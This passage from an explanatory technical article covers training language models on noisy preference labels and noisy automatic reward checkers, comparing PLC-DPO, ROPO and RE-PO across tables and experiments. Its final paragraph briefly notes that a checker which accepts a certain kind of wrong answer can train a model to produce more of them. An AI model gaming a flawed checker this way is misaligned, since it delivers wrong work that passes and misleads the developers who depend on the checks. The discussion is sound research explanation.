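| Collection and flip rate | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, no flips | 46.0 | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| Nectar, 20% | 49.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
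| Nectar, 30% | 55.1 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix, no flips | 49.2 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% | 49.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% | 49.8 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO gained about equally when labels were flipped, but ROPO did very badly on one dataset with no flipped labels. RE-PO was hardly better than plain DPO, though a team with a competing method ran it. On UltraFeedback, Cho and colleagues also compared models trained on flipped labels with models trained with plain DPO on unflipped ones. With 30% of the labels flipped, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model won 61.9% of its comparisons after PLC-DPO, 56.9% after ROPO and 38.8% after RE-PO. That test had only 80 prompts, and PLC-DPO's result on them varied by about 7 points between random seeds.

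It is less clear how well PLC-DPO finds the flipped pairs. With 20% random flips, its average weight for reversal was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others, and it ranked a flipped pair above an unflipped one 73% of the time. When Cho and colleagues flipped hard pairs instead, at a rate of 5%, the method gave flipped pairs a weight of 0.07 and the others 0.28, and its ranking was right 29% of the time, which is worse than chance. At a flip rate of 30%, its ranking was right 59% of the time. The method can therefore improve the model's answers while reversing many labels that had not been flipped, and some of its benefit probably comes from weakening the training signal on pairs with small margins. As with any method that relabels data using the model's own predictions, training can also reinforce the model's early mistakes.

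### Disagreement without error

Two people who prefer different answers may both be right about what they prefer, whereas the label "dog" on a picture of a cat is wrong whoever looks at it. Such disagreement is common in MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements for each pair of answers. Of the 10,461 pairs that Cho and colleagues used, the annotators agreed fully on 42%. For another 12%, the most frequent verdict was a tie.

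Such disagreement cannot be distinguished from label noise using the labels alone, just as the labels alone cannot determine the noise matrix in image classification. If 74% of labels favour answer A, perhaps 90% of people prefer it and a fifth of the labels are flipped, or perhaps 74% prefer it and every label is correct. Robust DPO with e = 0.2 assumes the first explanation and trains the model towards 90%, which exaggerates the majority's preference if the second is true. If more than 80% of people prefer A and every label is correct, the corrected target is above 100%, and the margin grows for as long as training continues.

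The flip rate varies from pair to pair, since annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Suppose every pair has a clear winner, but annotators flip 5% of the easy pairs and 35% of the hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average flip rate is 20%. Correcting with that average gives the model a target probability for the better answer of 75% on hard pairs, when it should be 100%, and 125% on easy pairs, which no model can reach.

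PLC-DPO's third option, treating a pair as a tie, addresses annotator disagreement directly but responds to it only weakly. The average weight for a tie was 0.081 on pairs where the annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they were split and 0.100 where most chose a tie. When Cho and colleagues removed this option, the average win rate over four sets of prompts fell from 59.0% to 57.6%. Removing the option to reverse a label lowered it to 51.6%.

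Researchers also lack a clean test set. The IMDb experiment avoids this problem by using a classifier to define the correct labels. Most other studies use a language model or a reward model to judge which answer is better, so the measured gain depends on the judge. In one set of 80 prompts, PLC-DPO beat plain DPO on 76.9% when a reward model was the judge and on 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. Model judgments also differ from human ones. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, PaLM 2-L and human raters chose the same plan 81.3% of the time.

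### Rewards from automatic checkers

For programming and mathematics, developers can replace the preference label with a program that checks each answer and returns a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Suppose the checker rejects a fraction a of right answers and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones. A model that is right with probability p gets an average reward of (1 − a − b)p + b, the same formula as for noisy class probabilities. As long as a + b is below 1, a more accurate model still gets a higher average reward.

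Backward correction replaces the reward R with (R − b)/(1 − a − b), whose average is p. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a pass gets a reward of 1.29 and a fail gets −0.14. But some reinforcement learning methods subtract the average reward of several answers to the same prompt and divide by the spread of those rewards. This cancels the correction's shift and scale, so correcting with constant rates would change nothing.

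Assuming constant rates also leaves out the more serious errors. If the checker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, training can teach the model to produce that kind more often, which raises b. A rate measured on the starting model's answers would then soon be out of date.
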